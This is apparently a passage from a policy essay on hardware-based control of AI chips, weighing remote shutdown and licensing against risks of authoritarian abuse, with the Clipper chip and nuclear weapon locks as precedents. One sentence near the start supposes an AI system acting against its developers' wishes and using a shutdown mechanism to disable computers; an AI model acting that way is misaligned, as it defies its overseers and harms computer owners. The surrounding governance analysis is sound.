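Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of computing could help governments suppress dissent, and that companies might try to use the regulator against their competitors. They add that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computers. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course is riskier. If the power to halt chips raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by a tenth of a percentage point,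 someone who considered such a dictatorship as bad as extinction would see no net benefit.

The stakes strengthen the case for some control, but they also mean it needs stronger safeguards. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviews of the rules at least once a year, access to the courts and public reports. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China jointly in charge of the agreement they propose. Each country would have good reason to object if the other abused it, but less reason if both used it to hold back a third country.

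### The Clipper chip and the nuclear locks

The Clipper chip of 1993 is a better guide than the starter interrupter to the politics of building government power into a commercial product. The US government split the key to each chip between two agencies, so officials needed both halves to read a user's messages. This safeguard won over few buyers, since people who distrusted the government had little reason to feel safer just because two of its agencies had to cooperate.

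The Clipper chip's failure makes the commercial prospects of hardware controls on AI chips look worse than they are. Anyone with enough skill could write encryption software without a back door, and users could copy it for almost nothing, but nobody can copy a leading AI chip that way. A shutdown is also easier to detect than secret surveillance, because the owner of a halted data centre would notice it at once.

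Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, are closer to the chip proposals than vehicle controls are in the scale of harm they are meant to prevent. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. Allied soldiers might have a weapon nearby but could not use it without an American code. Sastry and colleagues cite these locks as a precedent for requiring several parties to approve a large AI training run. They also note that each party with a veto gains great power over what others may develop.

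The locks show that a state will accept a serious restriction on its most important equipment when unauthorised use would be disastrous. But the state that imposed them also owned the weapons. Armed guards also limited how long an intruder could work on a weapon, whereas a smuggler would have years to work on a chip.

Even the military has reason to worry that a lock will fail at the wrong moment. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

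Nuclear weapon locks are too optimistic a precedent for how readily owners would accept licences on their AI chips. A nuclear weapon deters attack even while locked, and it may never need its code. An AI chip earns its owner money only while it runs, so under an expiring licence it would need a new code every few days for years, and each missed code would cost the owner money.
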